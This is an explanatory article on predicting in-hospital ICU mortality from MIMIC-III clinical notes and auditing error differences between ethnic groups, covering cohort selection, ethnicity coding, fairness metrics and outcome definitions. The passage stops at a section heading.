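# Predicting ICU deaths from clinical notes in MIMIC-III, and how the errors differ between ethnic groups

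## The database, the notes and the prediction task

Intensive care units (ICUs) treat the sickest patients in a hospital, and many of them die before discharge. Researchers have long estimated each patient's risk with severity scores, fixed formulas that turn measures such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results into points. Newer models also use clinical notes, the free text that nurses, physicians and other staff write in the record. Much of the public research on such notes uses one database, MIMIC-III, which also records each patient's self-reported ethnicity, so researchers can compare how well a model works for different groups. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) found that the error rates of a model trained on the notes differed between ethnic groups. How far that finding can be trusted depends on the data, the exact prediction task and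 how errors are defined.

### MIMIC-III

A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, from the routine records of one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, count 53,423 ICU stays by 38,597 adults between 2001 and 2012, spread over 49,785 hospital admissions. (Their text once calls the 53,423 "hospital admissions", but their patient table lists them as ICU stays.) The median age was 65.8 years, and the median ICU stay was 2.1 days. Patients died in hospital in about 11.5% of the admissions. The rate ranged from 4.6% for patients who started in the cardiac surgery recovery unit to 14.5% for those who started in the medical ICU.

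Researchers anywhere can use the data for free once they have taken a course on research with human subjects and signed a data use agreement. Before release, the MIT team removed names, addresses and other identifiers. It also shifted each patient's dates to between 2100 and 2200, keeping the intervals between events the same.

MIMIC-III contains 2,083,180 notes, according to its official documentation. In *Uncovering Variations in Clinical Notes for NLP Modeling*, Liu, Capurro and colleagues sorted the notes into five types and measured their length. The table combines their figures with descriptions of the notes' content from *FactEHR* (2024) and *FineEHR* (2023).

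| Type of note | What it records | Number | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | The patient's condition at a given time, body system by body system | 1,046,000 | 156 |
| Radiology | Findings from X-rays, CT and MRI scans | 522,000 | 203 |
| Physician | The patient's status over the past day and the plan for the next | 142,000 | 849 |
| Discharge summary | The whole stay, with history, key findings and medicines at discharge | 60,000 | 1,402 |
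| Other | Mainly reports on heart tracings (ECG) and heart ultrasound (echo) | 314,000 | 108 |

Nurses wrote half of the notes in MIMIC-III. In *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes*, Hsu, Karnwal and colleagues (2020) found nursing notes in 73.0% of the admissions they analysed, but physician notes, which are long, in only 18.2%. A model trained on MIMIC-III's clinical notes therefore learns largely from nurses' notes. The labels are also inconsistent, and according to *DENSE* (2025) the physician category alone contains more than 800 different descriptions, some of them misspelled. Discharge summaries exist for nearly every admission, but studies of in-hospital death leave them out because they tend to reveal the outcome.

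### What text adds to measurements

Notes can hold information that monitors don't record. For *MIMIC-III-Ext-Notes*, Liu, Bouvier and colleagues (2026) had clinicians annotate 150 nursing notes, focusing on diseases, symptoms and mental or behavioural problems because the structured parts of a record often lack them. Notes also contain judgements and decisions, such as a nurse's impression that a patient is getting worse or an account of a talk with the family.

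Results from early models strongly supported using the notes. Researchers measured the models' accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The review *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* describes work by Lehman and colleagues in which adding topics from the notes to a severity score raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.82.

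In *Unfolding Physiological State*, Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2014) used 473,764 notes on 19,308 patients from MIMIC-II, the predecessor of MIMIC-III. They ran a topic model, an algorithm that finds sets of words that tend to occur together, and described each note by its mix of 50 topics. Age, sex and a severity score at admission gave an AUC of 0.771 for death in hospital. Adding topics from the first 12 hours of notes raised the AUC to 0.840, and adding topics from 120 hours of notes gave 0.854 among patients whose stay lasted that long. Using every note from the stay raised it to 0.944, but that model can't be used at the bedside because nobody knows in advance which note will be the last.

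One of the topics most closely tied to death had "family", "care", "status" and "plan" among its top words, and Ghassemi and colleagues interpreted it as discussion of end-of-life care. Such discussion probably accounts for some of the predictive power of notes. Staff who already expect a death write differently, and a model can use that difference without detecting anything the staff missed.

Three structured variables are also a weak baseline. Hsu and colleagues repeated the comparison on MIMIC-III with 767 kinds of measurement, using only data from the first 24 hours. Logistic regression on the measurements reached an AUC of 0.892, and adding notes gave a negligible gain on every metric they tried. For early mortality prediction, notes therefore seem more like a substitute for a full set of measurements than an addition to it. For predicting readmission, however, the notes did better than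 the measurements. When they compared equal lengths of text, nursing notes predicted death best and ECG reports worst.

That weakens the practical case for note-based models in a hospital with good structured data, but the models are still interesting. Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi (2019) point out in *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?* that text is subjective, which makes it a likely route for bias to enter a prediction.

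### From notes to a predicted risk

The 2018 study by Chen and colleagues used a simple, fairly typical method. It took the notes from each patient's first 48 hours in the ICU and kept only the 10,000 most frequent words in the whole collection. (The 2019 study kept 5,000.) It then represented each patient as a list of 10,000 numbers, one per word, most of them zero.

The numbers are TF-IDF values, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its simplest form, the value of a word is

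count in this patient's notes × ln(number of patients ÷ number of patients whose notes contain the word).

If the word "patient" occurs in the notes of all 1,000 patients in a dataset, its value is zero for everyone, because ln(1) = 0. "Levophed", a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure, might occur in the notes of only 50 of them. Its second factor is then ln(1,000/50) = ln(20), or about 3, so a patient whose notes mention it four times gets a value of about 12. Most software also rescales each patient's list of values so that long records do not outweigh short ones.

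Logistic regression turns the list into a risk. It multiplies each word's value by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a sum z, and converts z to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). Suppose the constant is −3 and the weight of "levophed" is 0.15. A patient whose notes contain no word with a weight has z = −3 and a risk of 4.7%. The patient with four mentions of the drug has z = −3 + 0.15 × 12 = −1.2 and a risk of 23%.

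Training finds the weights that best fit patients whose outcomes are known. With 10,000 words and only thousands of patients, an unrestrained fit would pick up coincidences, such as a rare word that happened to occur in the notes of two people who died. To counter this, the training procedure uses an L1 penalty. It minimises the prediction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Every nonzero weight increases the penalty, and most words end up with a weight of exactly zero. Chen and colleagues fitted the weights on half of the patients, used a quarter to choose settings such as λ, and tested the model on the last quarter.

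The model outputs a risk of death for each patient. To get a yes-or-no prediction, someone has to choose a threshold and predict death for every patient whose risk is at or above it.

This method ignores word order, so "no sign of bleeding" and "bleeding" both raise the count for "bleeding". BERT models, a family of neural networks dating from 2018, process words in context. They first learn by filling in hidden words in huge amounts of text. A final layer, often much like logistic regression, then converts their internal numbers into a risk. These models often cannot take all the notes from an admission. Hsu and colleagues found a median of 6,437 tokens (words or pieces of words) per admission, whereas ClinicalBERT, a version further trained on MIMIC notes, takes at most 512. Clinical-Longformer takes 4,096, according to *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026). Even the model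 in *Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring* (2026) uses at most the latest five notes, each cut to 1,024 tokens.

Large language models can make predictions without task-specific training. In the test collection *BRIDGE* (2025), the model is given an admission note and asked to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the patient will die during the stay. Because this answer does not include a probability, researchers cannot adjust the decision threshold or compare predicted risk with actual death rates. Newer models also do not always perform better. When Hsu and colleagues gave ClinicalBERT selected passages for predicting readmission, it did about as well as logistic regression.

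### Measuring the errors

Imagine 100 patients, 14 of whom die in hospital. A model has sorted them into three levels of risk.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 3 | 57 |
| 20% | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 14 | 86 |

Put the threshold at 50%. The model then predicts ten deaths, of which five occur. It misses nine deaths and raises five false alarms.

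- **Zero-one loss** is the share of all patients with a wrong prediction: (9 + 5) ÷ 100 = 14%.
- The **false negative rate (FNR)** is the share of the patients who died whom the model had predicted to survive: 9 ÷ 14 = 64%.
- The **false positive rate (FPR)** is the share of the survivors whom the model had predicted to die: 5 ÷ 86 = 6%.

A rule that predicted survival for everybody would also have a zero-one loss of 14%, with an FNR of 100%. When deaths are rare, zero-one loss mostly reflects how the model classifies survivors. If the threshold is lowered to 20%, the model flags 40 patients and misses only three deaths, so the FNR drops to 21%. But 29 of those flags are false alarms, so the FPR rises to 34% and the zero-one loss more than doubles, to 32%. If missing a death is worse than a false alarm, the lower threshold may well be better.

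The AUC does not depend on a threshold. Pairing each of the 14 patients who died with each of the 86 survivors gives 1,204 pairs. The patient who died has the higher predicted risk in 747 of those pairs and the same risk as the survivor in 340. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (747 + 340 ÷ 2) ÷ 1,204 = 0.76.

The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so doubling every predicted risk would not change it. **Calibration** is how closely the predicted risks match the observed death rates. If a model is calibrated, 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk die, and the same holds at every other risk level. The invented model is perfectly calibrated, because 3 of the 60 patients with a predicted risk of 5% died, as did 6 of the 30 at 20% and 5 of the 10 at 50%.

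The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where death counts as 1 and survival as 0. Lower is better, and the score is sensitive to both ranking and calibration. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% contributes 0.8² = 0.64 if they die and 0.2² = 0.04 if they survive. The average over the whole table is 0.10, compared with 0.12 if everyone were given the same 14% risk.

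### Fairness between groups, and why the criteria collide

Suppose the same 100 patients are split into two groups of 50. The base rate, the share who die, is 20% in group A and 8% in group B.

| Predicted risk | Group A: patients (died) | Group B: patients (died) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 (1) | 40 (2) |
| 20% | 20 (4) | 10 (2) |
| 50% | 10 (5) | 0 (0) |
| Total | 50 (10) | 50 (4) |

Researchers commonly apply three fairness criteria to such a model. **Demographic parity** requires the model to predict death for the same share of each group. With the threshold at 20%, the model flags 30 of 50 patients in group A and 10 of 50 in group B, so it fails this criterion. Demographic parity makes little sense for mortality, because more patients in group A die.

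**Equalized odds** requires the same FNR and the same FPR in both groups. The model fails this criterion too. In A it misses one of ten deaths and falsely flags 21 of 40 survivors, while in B it misses two of four deaths and falsely flags 8 of 46 survivors. Error rates are hardly ever exactly equal in real data, so Chen and colleagues measure the gap between groups instead.

**Calibration within groups** requires that patients with the same predicted risk die at the same rate in each group. The model fully meets this criterion. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, one in five dies in both group A and group B.

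The same predictions are therefore fair by one respectable standard and badly unfair by another. A better model would narrow the error gaps, but as long as base rates differ, it could not in general close them and stay calibrated. This is easiest to see with a model that only outputs "alarm" or "no alarm". With the groups made ten times larger to keep the numbers whole, A has 100 deaths and 400 survivors, and B has 40 deaths and 460 survivors. If both groups have an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 25%, the alarm in A goes off for 80 patients who die and 100 who survive, so a patient with an alarm has a 44% chance of dying. In B, it goes off for 32 who die and 115 who survive, so the chance is only 22% despite the equal error rates.

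With graded risks, the two error rates could happen to match at one particular threshold. The conflict then reappears in the averages. Write p for a group's base rate, m₁ for the average risk the model gives to patients who die, and m₀ for the average risk it gives to survivors. If the model is calibrated, the average risk in the group equals the base rate:

p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀.

If both groups have the same m₁ and m₀ but different values of p, the equation can hold for both only if m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0. Such a model would give a 100% risk to everyone who dies and 0% to everyone else. In the table, m₁ is 34% in A and 13% in B. Chen and colleagues credit the general impossibility result to Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), and a relaxed version, which applies to the size of the gaps, to Jon Kleinberg and co-authors (2016).

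Death rates differ between the ethnic groups in MIMIC-III, so anyone auditing a model has to choose which criterion matters more. These differences also distort simpler comparisons. In the example, the Brier score is 0.13 in group A and 0.07 in group B, and the zero-one loss at the 20% threshold is 44% in A and 20% in B. Both measures make the model look much better for group B, although its predicted risks are equally trustworthy in both groups and it misses a far larger share of the deaths in B.

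### Why researchers still use MIMIC-III

MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, draws on the same hospital and now covers 2008 to 2022, according to *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset* (Barlas, 2025). It does not replace MIMIC-III as a source of bedside notes. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports, but no bedside notes written by nurses or physicians during the stay. PhysioNet hosts both databases, and its *2026 News* (2026) lists no release of bedside notes up to 7 November.

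Researchers who want to predict deaths from the text of MIMIC-IV have to work around this. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* instead predicts death within 30 days of leaving hospital, using 49,832 discharge notes, about 1,830 of which preceded such a death. *A Clinical Point Cloud Paradigm for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction* (2026) keeps only the parts of the summary that staff could have known on arrival: the chief complaint, the medicines on admission and the past medical history. Its chest X-rays, however, come from the 48 hours before discharge, and the paper acknowledges that this set-up does not establish how well the model would do early in a stay.

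MIMIC-III includes notes written throughout a patient's ICU stay. In a sepsis cohort of 15,415 of its patients, *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) reports that nursing notes were available at 94.2% of the points where the model had to recommend a treatment. Adding those notes to the measurements raised the estimated value of the recommendations by 8.7%. New mortality models still use the database for its notes. For example, the model in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) combines vital signs with notes from the first 48 hours. However, all the notes come from one hospital, and the newest dates from 2012. Barlas worries that the shortage of comparable data will push researchers to use the MIMIC databases in general for purposes they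 don't suit.

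## Choosing the patients, the notes and the ethnic categories

Before training a mortality model on MIMIC-III, researchers must decide which patients to include, what text to give the model and how to sort patients into ethnic groups. These choices affect each group's death rate, which in turn affects most measures of error. In Chen and colleagues' cohort, for instance, the group with the highest death rate probably consists mostly of people whose ethnicity the hospital did not know.

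### From 38,597 adults to 25,879

Chen and colleagues kept 25,879 of the 38,597 adults in MIMIC-III, about two-thirds. They included only patients who stayed in the ICU for more than 48 hours. The model used notes from the first 48 hours, excluding discharge notes, to predict whether each patient would later die in hospital.

These rules guard against leakage, where the input contains traces of the outcome that nobody would have at the time of a real prediction. Notes from the end of a stay often describe a patient dying or preparing to go home. The 48-hour cut-off keeps most of these notes out, and the minimum stay excludes patients who died sooner, whose early notes would include the death. The minimum stay also gives staff the same two days to write about every patient, so the model can't treat a thin record as a sign of an early death or a quick recovery.

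Discharge summaries should not exist yet for patients still in the ICU, so excluding them mainly guards against notes with a wrong or missing time. Barlas found that recorded times in MIMIC-IV can be inaccurate. Nurses often charted observations in hourly blocks, so one made at 04:23 could appear under 04:00, and staff sometimes confirmed a value shortly before the time it supposedly described. Errors this small hardly matter over 48 hours, except for patients who die soon after the cut-off.

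The minimum stay removes people at both extremes: those who died within two days and those who left quickly because they were doing well. A rough calculation suggests how many deaths it costs. The 11.5% death rate across all admissions in MIMIC-III amounts to some 5,700 deaths. The death rate in the cohort is 13.8%, or about 3,600 deaths. More than a third of the deaths are therefore missing. Most were probably early deaths, although the cohort may also have lost some that happened in a patient's second or later admission. (The cohort looks sicker than the full database only because 11.5% is a share of admissions. As a share of patients, the figure for the full database is about 15%.)

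A model trained on this cohort predicts death for patients still in the ICU on their third day. It may work much less well at admission, when nobody knows who will stay that long.

The rules also leave no gap between the last note and the outcome. A patient who dies in hour 49 is in the cohort, even though the notes may already describe staff withdrawing treatment. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025) leaves a six-hour gap by using the first 24 hours of data and including only patients with at least 30 hours. This excludes the most obvious cases, but staff may expect a death for much longer than six hours.

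The shorter minimum stay also produces a larger cohort of 33,721 patients, with 30% more White patients than the 2018 cohort (23,887 against 18,377) but only 10% more Black patients (2,567 against 2,327). This is weak evidence that a minimum stay affects groups unequally, perhaps because Black patients were more likely to stay beyond 48 hours. The FAME study also counts only first ICU visits, starts at a lower age and may have coded ethnicity differently, any of which could contribute to the difference.

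### Which notes to use and how to prepare them

Chen and colleagues used every type of note except discharge notes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, also predicted death from the first 48 hours, but they kept only nursing and physician notes to avoid poor-quality text. Their BERT model could not process all the text, so they used only the latest passages, up to 30, reasoning that later notes are more informative. That is sensible if the aim is accuracy, but it also favours the notes most likely to include a statement that treatment is failing.

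Their cohort has a death rate of 13.2% and 15,892 records, about 10,000 fewer than Chen and colleagues' cohort. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a similar 48-hour cohort from measurements alone. They excluded patients aged 90 or over and admissions with more than one ICU stay, and still had 21,139 patients. The need for usable nursing or physician notes may explain some of the difference.

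Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, used only notes written by nurses, with 668,768 notes on 28,032 MIMIC-III patients. Because they were testing whether a model could recognise a patient's race from the text, leakage of the outcome was not a concern, and they could use notes from the whole of each patient's first stay. They also included newborns from the neonatal ICU, so the death rate in their cohort would not be comparable with those in the other cohorts.

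Researchers then have to turn the text into numbers, and small technical choices at this stage can have large effects. In *Impact of Different Approaches to Preparing Notes for Analysis*, Mahendra, Luo and colleagues trained mortality models on the notes of 10,000 ICU patients at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF). They compared raw text with text they had cleaned, stemmed (cut down to common roots, so that "bleeding" and "bleeds" count as the same word) and converted to TF-IDF values. They tested the models on 27,058 patients from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that supplied MIMIC's data.

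| Test patients | AUC with raw text | AUC after full preparation |
|---|---|---|
| UCSF | 0.84 (0.80–0.89) | 0.89 (0.85–0.94) |
| Beth Israel Deaconess | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The confidence intervals for San Francisco overlap, so the gain there is somewhat uncertain. In Boston, the AUC rose by 0.11 without any new information about the patients. These figures cover all patients together, so they don't show whether preparation helps some ethnic groups more than others. It could, because a term common only in a small group's notes may not make the 2018 study's list of 10,000 words.

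### Five groups from one field

The ethnicity field in MIMIC-III contains dozens of values, which Chen and colleagues merged into five groups. The numbers of deaths below are calculated from their group sizes and death rates.

| Group | Patients | Share of cohort | Died in hospital | Deaths (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 583 | 2.3% | 14.2% | 83 |
| Black | 2,327 | 9.0% | 10.9% | 254 |
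| Hispanic | 832 | 3.2% | 10.3% | 86 |
| Other | 3,761 | 14.5% | 18.4% | 692 |
| White | 18,377 | 71.0% | 13.4% | 2,463 |

(The groups add up to 25,880, one more than the total in the text of the paper, which also gives slightly different percentages.)

The difference in death rates between Asian and White patients could be due to chance, because the 95% margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points for Asian patients and 0.5 for White patients. Chance is a poor explanation for the lower rates among Black and Hispanic patients and the much higher rate in the "Other" group.

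The small groups are a serious problem for an audit of errors. Chen and colleagues set aside a quarter of the patients for testing, and among these only about 21 Asian patients and about as many Hispanic patients would have died. Each death the model fails to predict therefore raises the group's false negative rate by almost five percentage points.

Age probably explains part of the lower death rate among Black patients. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) reports that the median age in MIMIC-IV was 67 for White ICU patients and 60 for African-American ones. In the cohort of Pfohl and colleagues, the death rate rose from 5.6% among patients under 30 to 18.4% among those aged 75 or over. A low death rate therefore doesn't mean that a group is doing well for its age. The same 2025 paper reports that Indigenous patients in an Australian and New Zealand ICU database died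 at almost the same rate as other patients (7.9% against 7.5%), even though their median age was 16 years lower.

Merging the groups further can reverse a comparison. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) uses the same kind of word features as Chen and colleagues but only two ethnic groups, white and nonwhite. It also splits patients by age and survival, which gives eight groups, the smallest with 0.4% of the data. If the five groups in the table are merged into White and nonwhite, 14.8% of nonwhite patients died, compared with 13.4% of White patients. Without the "Other" group, the nonwhite figure drops to 11.3%, below that of White patients.

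Adam and colleagues avoided the problem by including only patients recorded as Black or White, because the remaining groups were small. They also objected to combining very different populations, which they believe limited an earlier attempt to detect race from notes. Their comparison is cleaner, but it provides no evidence about Asian or Hispanic patients.

### Who is in the "Other" group

Chen and colleagues do not list the ethnicity values they counted as "Other". Pfohl and colleagues used only three groups in their main analysis, but they published a more detailed breakdown of their cohort, which is similar to Chen's.

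| Recorded ethnicity | Patients | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| White | 14,995 | 12.9% |
| Black | 2,015 | 9.2% |
| Hispanic | 679 | 8.1% |
| Asian | 492 | 13.8% |
| Other or no matching category | 573 | 14.0% |
| Declined to answer | 199 | 12.6% |
| Unknown | 2,186 | 20.3% |

Combining the last three rows gives 2,958 patients with a death rate of 18.6%, almost exactly the 18.4% that Chen and colleagues found for their "Other" group. Patients of unknown ethnicity make up 74% of these patients and 81% of the deaths. Without them, the death rate falls to 13.6%, close to that of White patients. It is therefore very likely that the "Other" group in the 2018 study consists largely of patients whose ethnicity is missing, and that these patients account for its high death rate.

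One possible reason patients of unknown ethnicity die so often is that many are too ill to be asked. Staff can't question someone who arrives unconscious and alone. They can fill in the field later if the patient recovers, but it may stay empty if the patient dies. In that case, death would itself be a cause of missing ethnicity, and membership of the "Other" group would be a clue to the outcome.

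Patients who declined to give their ethnicity are a useful comparison, because they or their relatives must have been able to respond. Their death rate was ordinary. Pfohl and colleagues found a clearer contrast among 212,140 hospital patients at Stanford. About 2.1% of all the patients died, compared with 5.7% of those whose race or ethnicity was unknown and 0.9% of those who had declined to state it.

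MIMIC-IV shows the same pattern. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* tested a severity score based on organ failure. Race or ethnicity was unknown for 14.3% of patients, and 14.1% of these died in the ICU, compared with 7.2% of all patients. Their odds of death were about 1.9 times what the score implied, so greater severity, as measured by the score, can't fully explain the excess. Some patients may die before anyone records their race or ethnicity, or the score may capture their illnesses badly. *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care* covers 1,259 people who died in one hospital's critical care units. More than 20% had an unknown race and ethnicity, and they were among the sickest.

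This pattern does not hold everywhere. In English National Health Service emergency departments, 14.9% of records lacked a known ethnicity, according to *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records*. Ethnicity was more often unknown for younger patients, those who needed only low-level care and those who spent less time in the department. In eICU, a database of ICU stays from across the United States, Pfohl and colleagues found a death rate of 11.8% for patients of "other or unknown" ethnicity, the same as for White patients.

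These findings are compatible if ethnicity goes missing when staff have little chance to ask, which in an emergency department often means a short visit. A 48-hour minimum stay excludes short visits, so severe illness becomes a more likely reason. The figures do not show why the field was empty for any particular patient, and emergency transfers from other hospitals, with little paperwork and no earlier visits on record, could produce a similar pattern. "Other" probably includes some patients who were too ill to be asked, but their number is unknown.

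Studies of MIMIC-III treat patients without a recorded ethnicity very differently, which changes the apparent make-up of the database. Zhang and colleagues dropped patients of unknown ethnicity from their ethnic comparisons, and described the remaining "Other" category as poorly labelled and very mixed. *MedEqualizer* (2025) has separate "Unknown" and "Other" categories, with 15.2% and 3.5% of patients. It excludes patients marked "Unable to Obtain", the label that most clearly suggests the patient could not answer. It also has no Hispanic category, so Hispanic patients must be under one of the remaining labels.

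| Study | White patients | Patients of unknown ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 71.0% | Probably in "Other" |
| *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* | 70.8% | Probably in "Other" |
| Pfohl and colleagues | 70.9% | In "Other" |
| *MedEqualizer* | 71.2% | In a separate group |
| Zhang and colleagues | 80.9% | Left out of ethnic comparisons |

The last figure is less unusual than it looks, because Pfohl and colleagues' cohort would also be 80% White without the patients whose ethnicity was unknown or who declined to give it.

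Dropping the patients of unknown ethnicity would remove 10% of the patients but 16% of the deaths in the cohort of Pfohl and colleagues. These patients belong to some ethnic group, even if the hospital didn't record it, so the death rates of the named groups are probably too low. If a tenth of them were Black and died at the same rate as the other unknown patients, including them would raise the Black group's death rate from 9.2% to 10.3%. If unknown patients are put in the "Other" group instead, a high error rate there is hard to interpret as unfairness to any ethnic minority. An audit can avoid both dropping and merging these patients by reporting them separately.

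### Who gets into the ICU

Every figure so far describes people already in hospital, most of them in an ICU. Clinicians decided whom to admit to the ICU. If they applied a stricter standard to one ethnic group, that group's ICU patients would be sicker on average and a larger share of them would die, even if the groups were equally ill when they arrived at the hospital.

In *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring*, Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate these standards from 425,087 emergency department visits in MIMIC-IV. The database shows whether a patient died in hospital only if the hospital admitted them, so the outcomes of people sent home from the emergency department are missing, or "censored".

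Their model assumes that a clinician estimates each patient's risk of death and compares the estimate with two thresholds. Patients below the lower threshold go home, those between the two go to an ordinary ward, and those above the higher one go to the ICU. A logistic regression on vital signs, pain and main complaint gives the average risk for patients with the same triage data. Individual risks vary around that average because clinicians notice things that the record omits, such as slurred speech. For patients who reach a ward, the model updates the risk with their age and applies the ICU threshold again.

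The thresholds can't be observed directly, so the model finds the ones that best reproduce the admissions and deaths in the data. If two groups have the same distribution of risk but one faces a higher threshold for ICU admission, a smaller share of its members will be admitted, and a larger share of those admitted will die. Sadhuka and colleagues fitted the model separately for each racial group.

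| Group | ICU threshold (95% interval) | Admitted to ICU | Died, of those admitted to ICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6.4% (5.5–7.3%) | 5.4% | 14.6% |
| White | 4.7% (4.5–4.9%) | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Black | 3.9% (3.6–4.2%) | 4.3% | 9.7% |
| Hispanic | 3.7% (3.1–4.3%) | 3.7% | 8.4% |

The risk threshold for ICU admission was apparently higher for Asian patients than for White patients, and lower for Black and Hispanic patients. Asian patients also had the highest threshold for hospital admission, at 0.8%, compared with 0.4% for Hispanic patients and 0.3% for Black and White patients.

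The ICU thresholds are in the same order as the death rates in the 2018 cohort, which suggests that admission decisions help to create the differences in base rates. This isn't independent confirmation, because the model infers the thresholds partly from ICU deaths at the same hospital, in a period that overlaps with MIMIC-III. The threshold for Black patients also doesn't mean that they entered the ICU more easily in practice, since only 4.3% of their emergency visits led to the ICU, compared with 7.4% for White patients. Within the model, this means that a smaller share of their visits involved a high risk of death.

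There are further reasons for caution. The model estimates risk in the emergency department without information on age, although clinicians there can see roughly how old a patient is and the groups differ in age. It covers only people who came through the emergency department, so it omits those who went to the ICU after planned surgery. Sadhuka and colleagues also left out the "Other" group because it wasn't specific enough, so the thresholds can't help to explain why that group had the highest death rate in the 2018 cohort. Discussing a similar gap between women and men, they stress that the model can't identify a cause. The gap could be due to bias, or one group could happen to arrive more often when the ICU is full.

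An audit of an ICU model covers only the patients admitted through these decisions, so it can't detect harm to people who never reached the ICU. If the thresholds are roughly right, the Asian patients it compares were also selected more strictly than the Black and Hispanic patients.

### What counts as a death

Chen and colleagues predict death in hospital, an outcome that depends partly on where a patient dies. Someone who moves to a hospice and dies two days later counts as a survivor, so the audit would count a prediction of death as a false positive. The same prediction would count as correct for a similar patient who stayed and died in hospital. Whether a patient moves may depend on the family's wishes, insurance or whether a hospice has a free bed. If these factors vary between ethnic groups, so will the measured error rates, even for a model that estimates the severity of illness equally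 well in all of them.

Transfers to other hospitals or care facilities cause the same problem. In *The impact of race and ethnicity on outcomes in 19,584 adults*, a study of patients hospitalized with COVID-19, 16.6% were transferred to another facility and their final outcomes were unknown. According to the paper, this could distort its racial comparisons if transfers or survival after them differed by race.

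About 3.7% of the MIMIC-IV discharge notes described earlier preceded a death within 30 days, which is not negligible. One way to remove the effect of where a patient dies is to count all deaths within a fixed period. In *Sentiment in nursing notes as an indicator of out-of-hospital mortality*, Waudby-Smith, Tran and colleagues (2018) used 30-day mortality for MIMIC-III patients to study whether the attitudes nurses expressed in their notes were related to survival.

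It does not remove the effect of decisions to limit treatment. Patients or their families may agree to a "do not resuscitate" (DNR) order, which tells staff not to attempt to restart the heart, or choose comfort care over further attempts at a cure. After such a decision, death is more likely and usually comes sooner. These decisions often appear in the notes. Zhang and colleagues included DNR orders among the topics of their test sentences, which they based on real MIMIC-III notes, with phrases as short as "pt is dnr".

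If a decision of this kind appears in the first 48 hours, a model can predict the death without learning much about the illness, and the clinicians who made the decision don't need the prediction. The rules that Chen and colleagues describe do not exclude these patients, but some other ICU studies do. For example, *Predicting Extubation Failure in Intensive Care* (2024), which uses MIMIC-IV to predict whether patients will cope without a breathing tube, leaves out those in palliative or end-of-life care. Doing the same in a mortality study would make the predictions more clinically useful, but it would remove many deaths from the data. It might also remove a larger share of deaths from some racial groups than from others, since *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care* found racial differences in resuscitation status at death and in the use of palliative care. Reporting results both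 with and without these patients would show how much they affect the findings.

### One hospital and its documentation

Better documentation could answer some of these questions. Barlas read the official descriptions of MIMIC-IV and found little in them about how the hospital collected demographic data. The same field appears as "ethnicity" in one place and "race" in another. Its value may change from one stay to the next, according to the documentation, which gives no procedure for recording it. It is therefore unclear how often "self-reported" ethnicity came from the patient. A study that uses a patient's first stay might also put them in a different group from a study that uses the last.

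Sex is also poorly described. The documentation defines it as "genotypical", which would require a genetic test, while the article that introduced the database calls it administrative. Barlas also questions the creators' statement that they did not clean the data since, for instance, they merged some records and removed the logs of who had opened or changed a patient's file. They also left out people on a list of those who needed "enhanced protection", without explaining who was on it. To protect privacy, they deleted the social history section from discharge summaries, which removed much of the information on patients' circumstances that might help explain differences between groups.

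All of this concerns MIMIC-IV, but MIMIC-III comes from the same hospital and shares its main limitation. Beth Israel Deaconess is a teaching hospital affiliated with Harvard, and research cited by Barlas has found lower death rates in teaching hospitals than elsewhere. Using figures from a US News hospital ranking, Barlas also reports that various non-White groups are represented at rates 45% to 75% lower among its patients than in the surrounding community. The hospital also treats fewer low-income and uninsured people than other hospitals.

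Other hospitals have quite different patients. In the data used by Adam and colleagues, about 20% of patients at Columbia University Medical Center in New York were Black, compared with about 10% in MIMIC-III. The best model from Mahendra and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.89 in San Francisco but 0.83 in Boston, although both hospitals are large American teaching hospitals.

Pfohl and colleagues applied nearly the same 48-hour rules to 30,680 patients in the eICU database, which allows a direct check on the base rates. Black patients again died less often than White patients (9.6% against 11.8%), so this difference is not unique to Boston. The low death rate of Hispanic patients may be specific to Boston, since it was 8.1% in MIMIC-III but 11.3% in eICU, almost the same as for White patients. Barlas advises anyone who builds a model on MIMIC-IV to test it on other data, preferably from the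 place where it will be used.

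## The 2018 audit of five ethnic groups

Chen and colleagues trained a single model on the whole cohort and compared its errors across the five groups. On their main measure, error was highest for patients in the "Other" group and lowest for Hispanic patients. In the paper's appendix, however, most groups have similar false negative and false positive rates. Differences in death rates between the groups can produce this pattern.

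### The experiment

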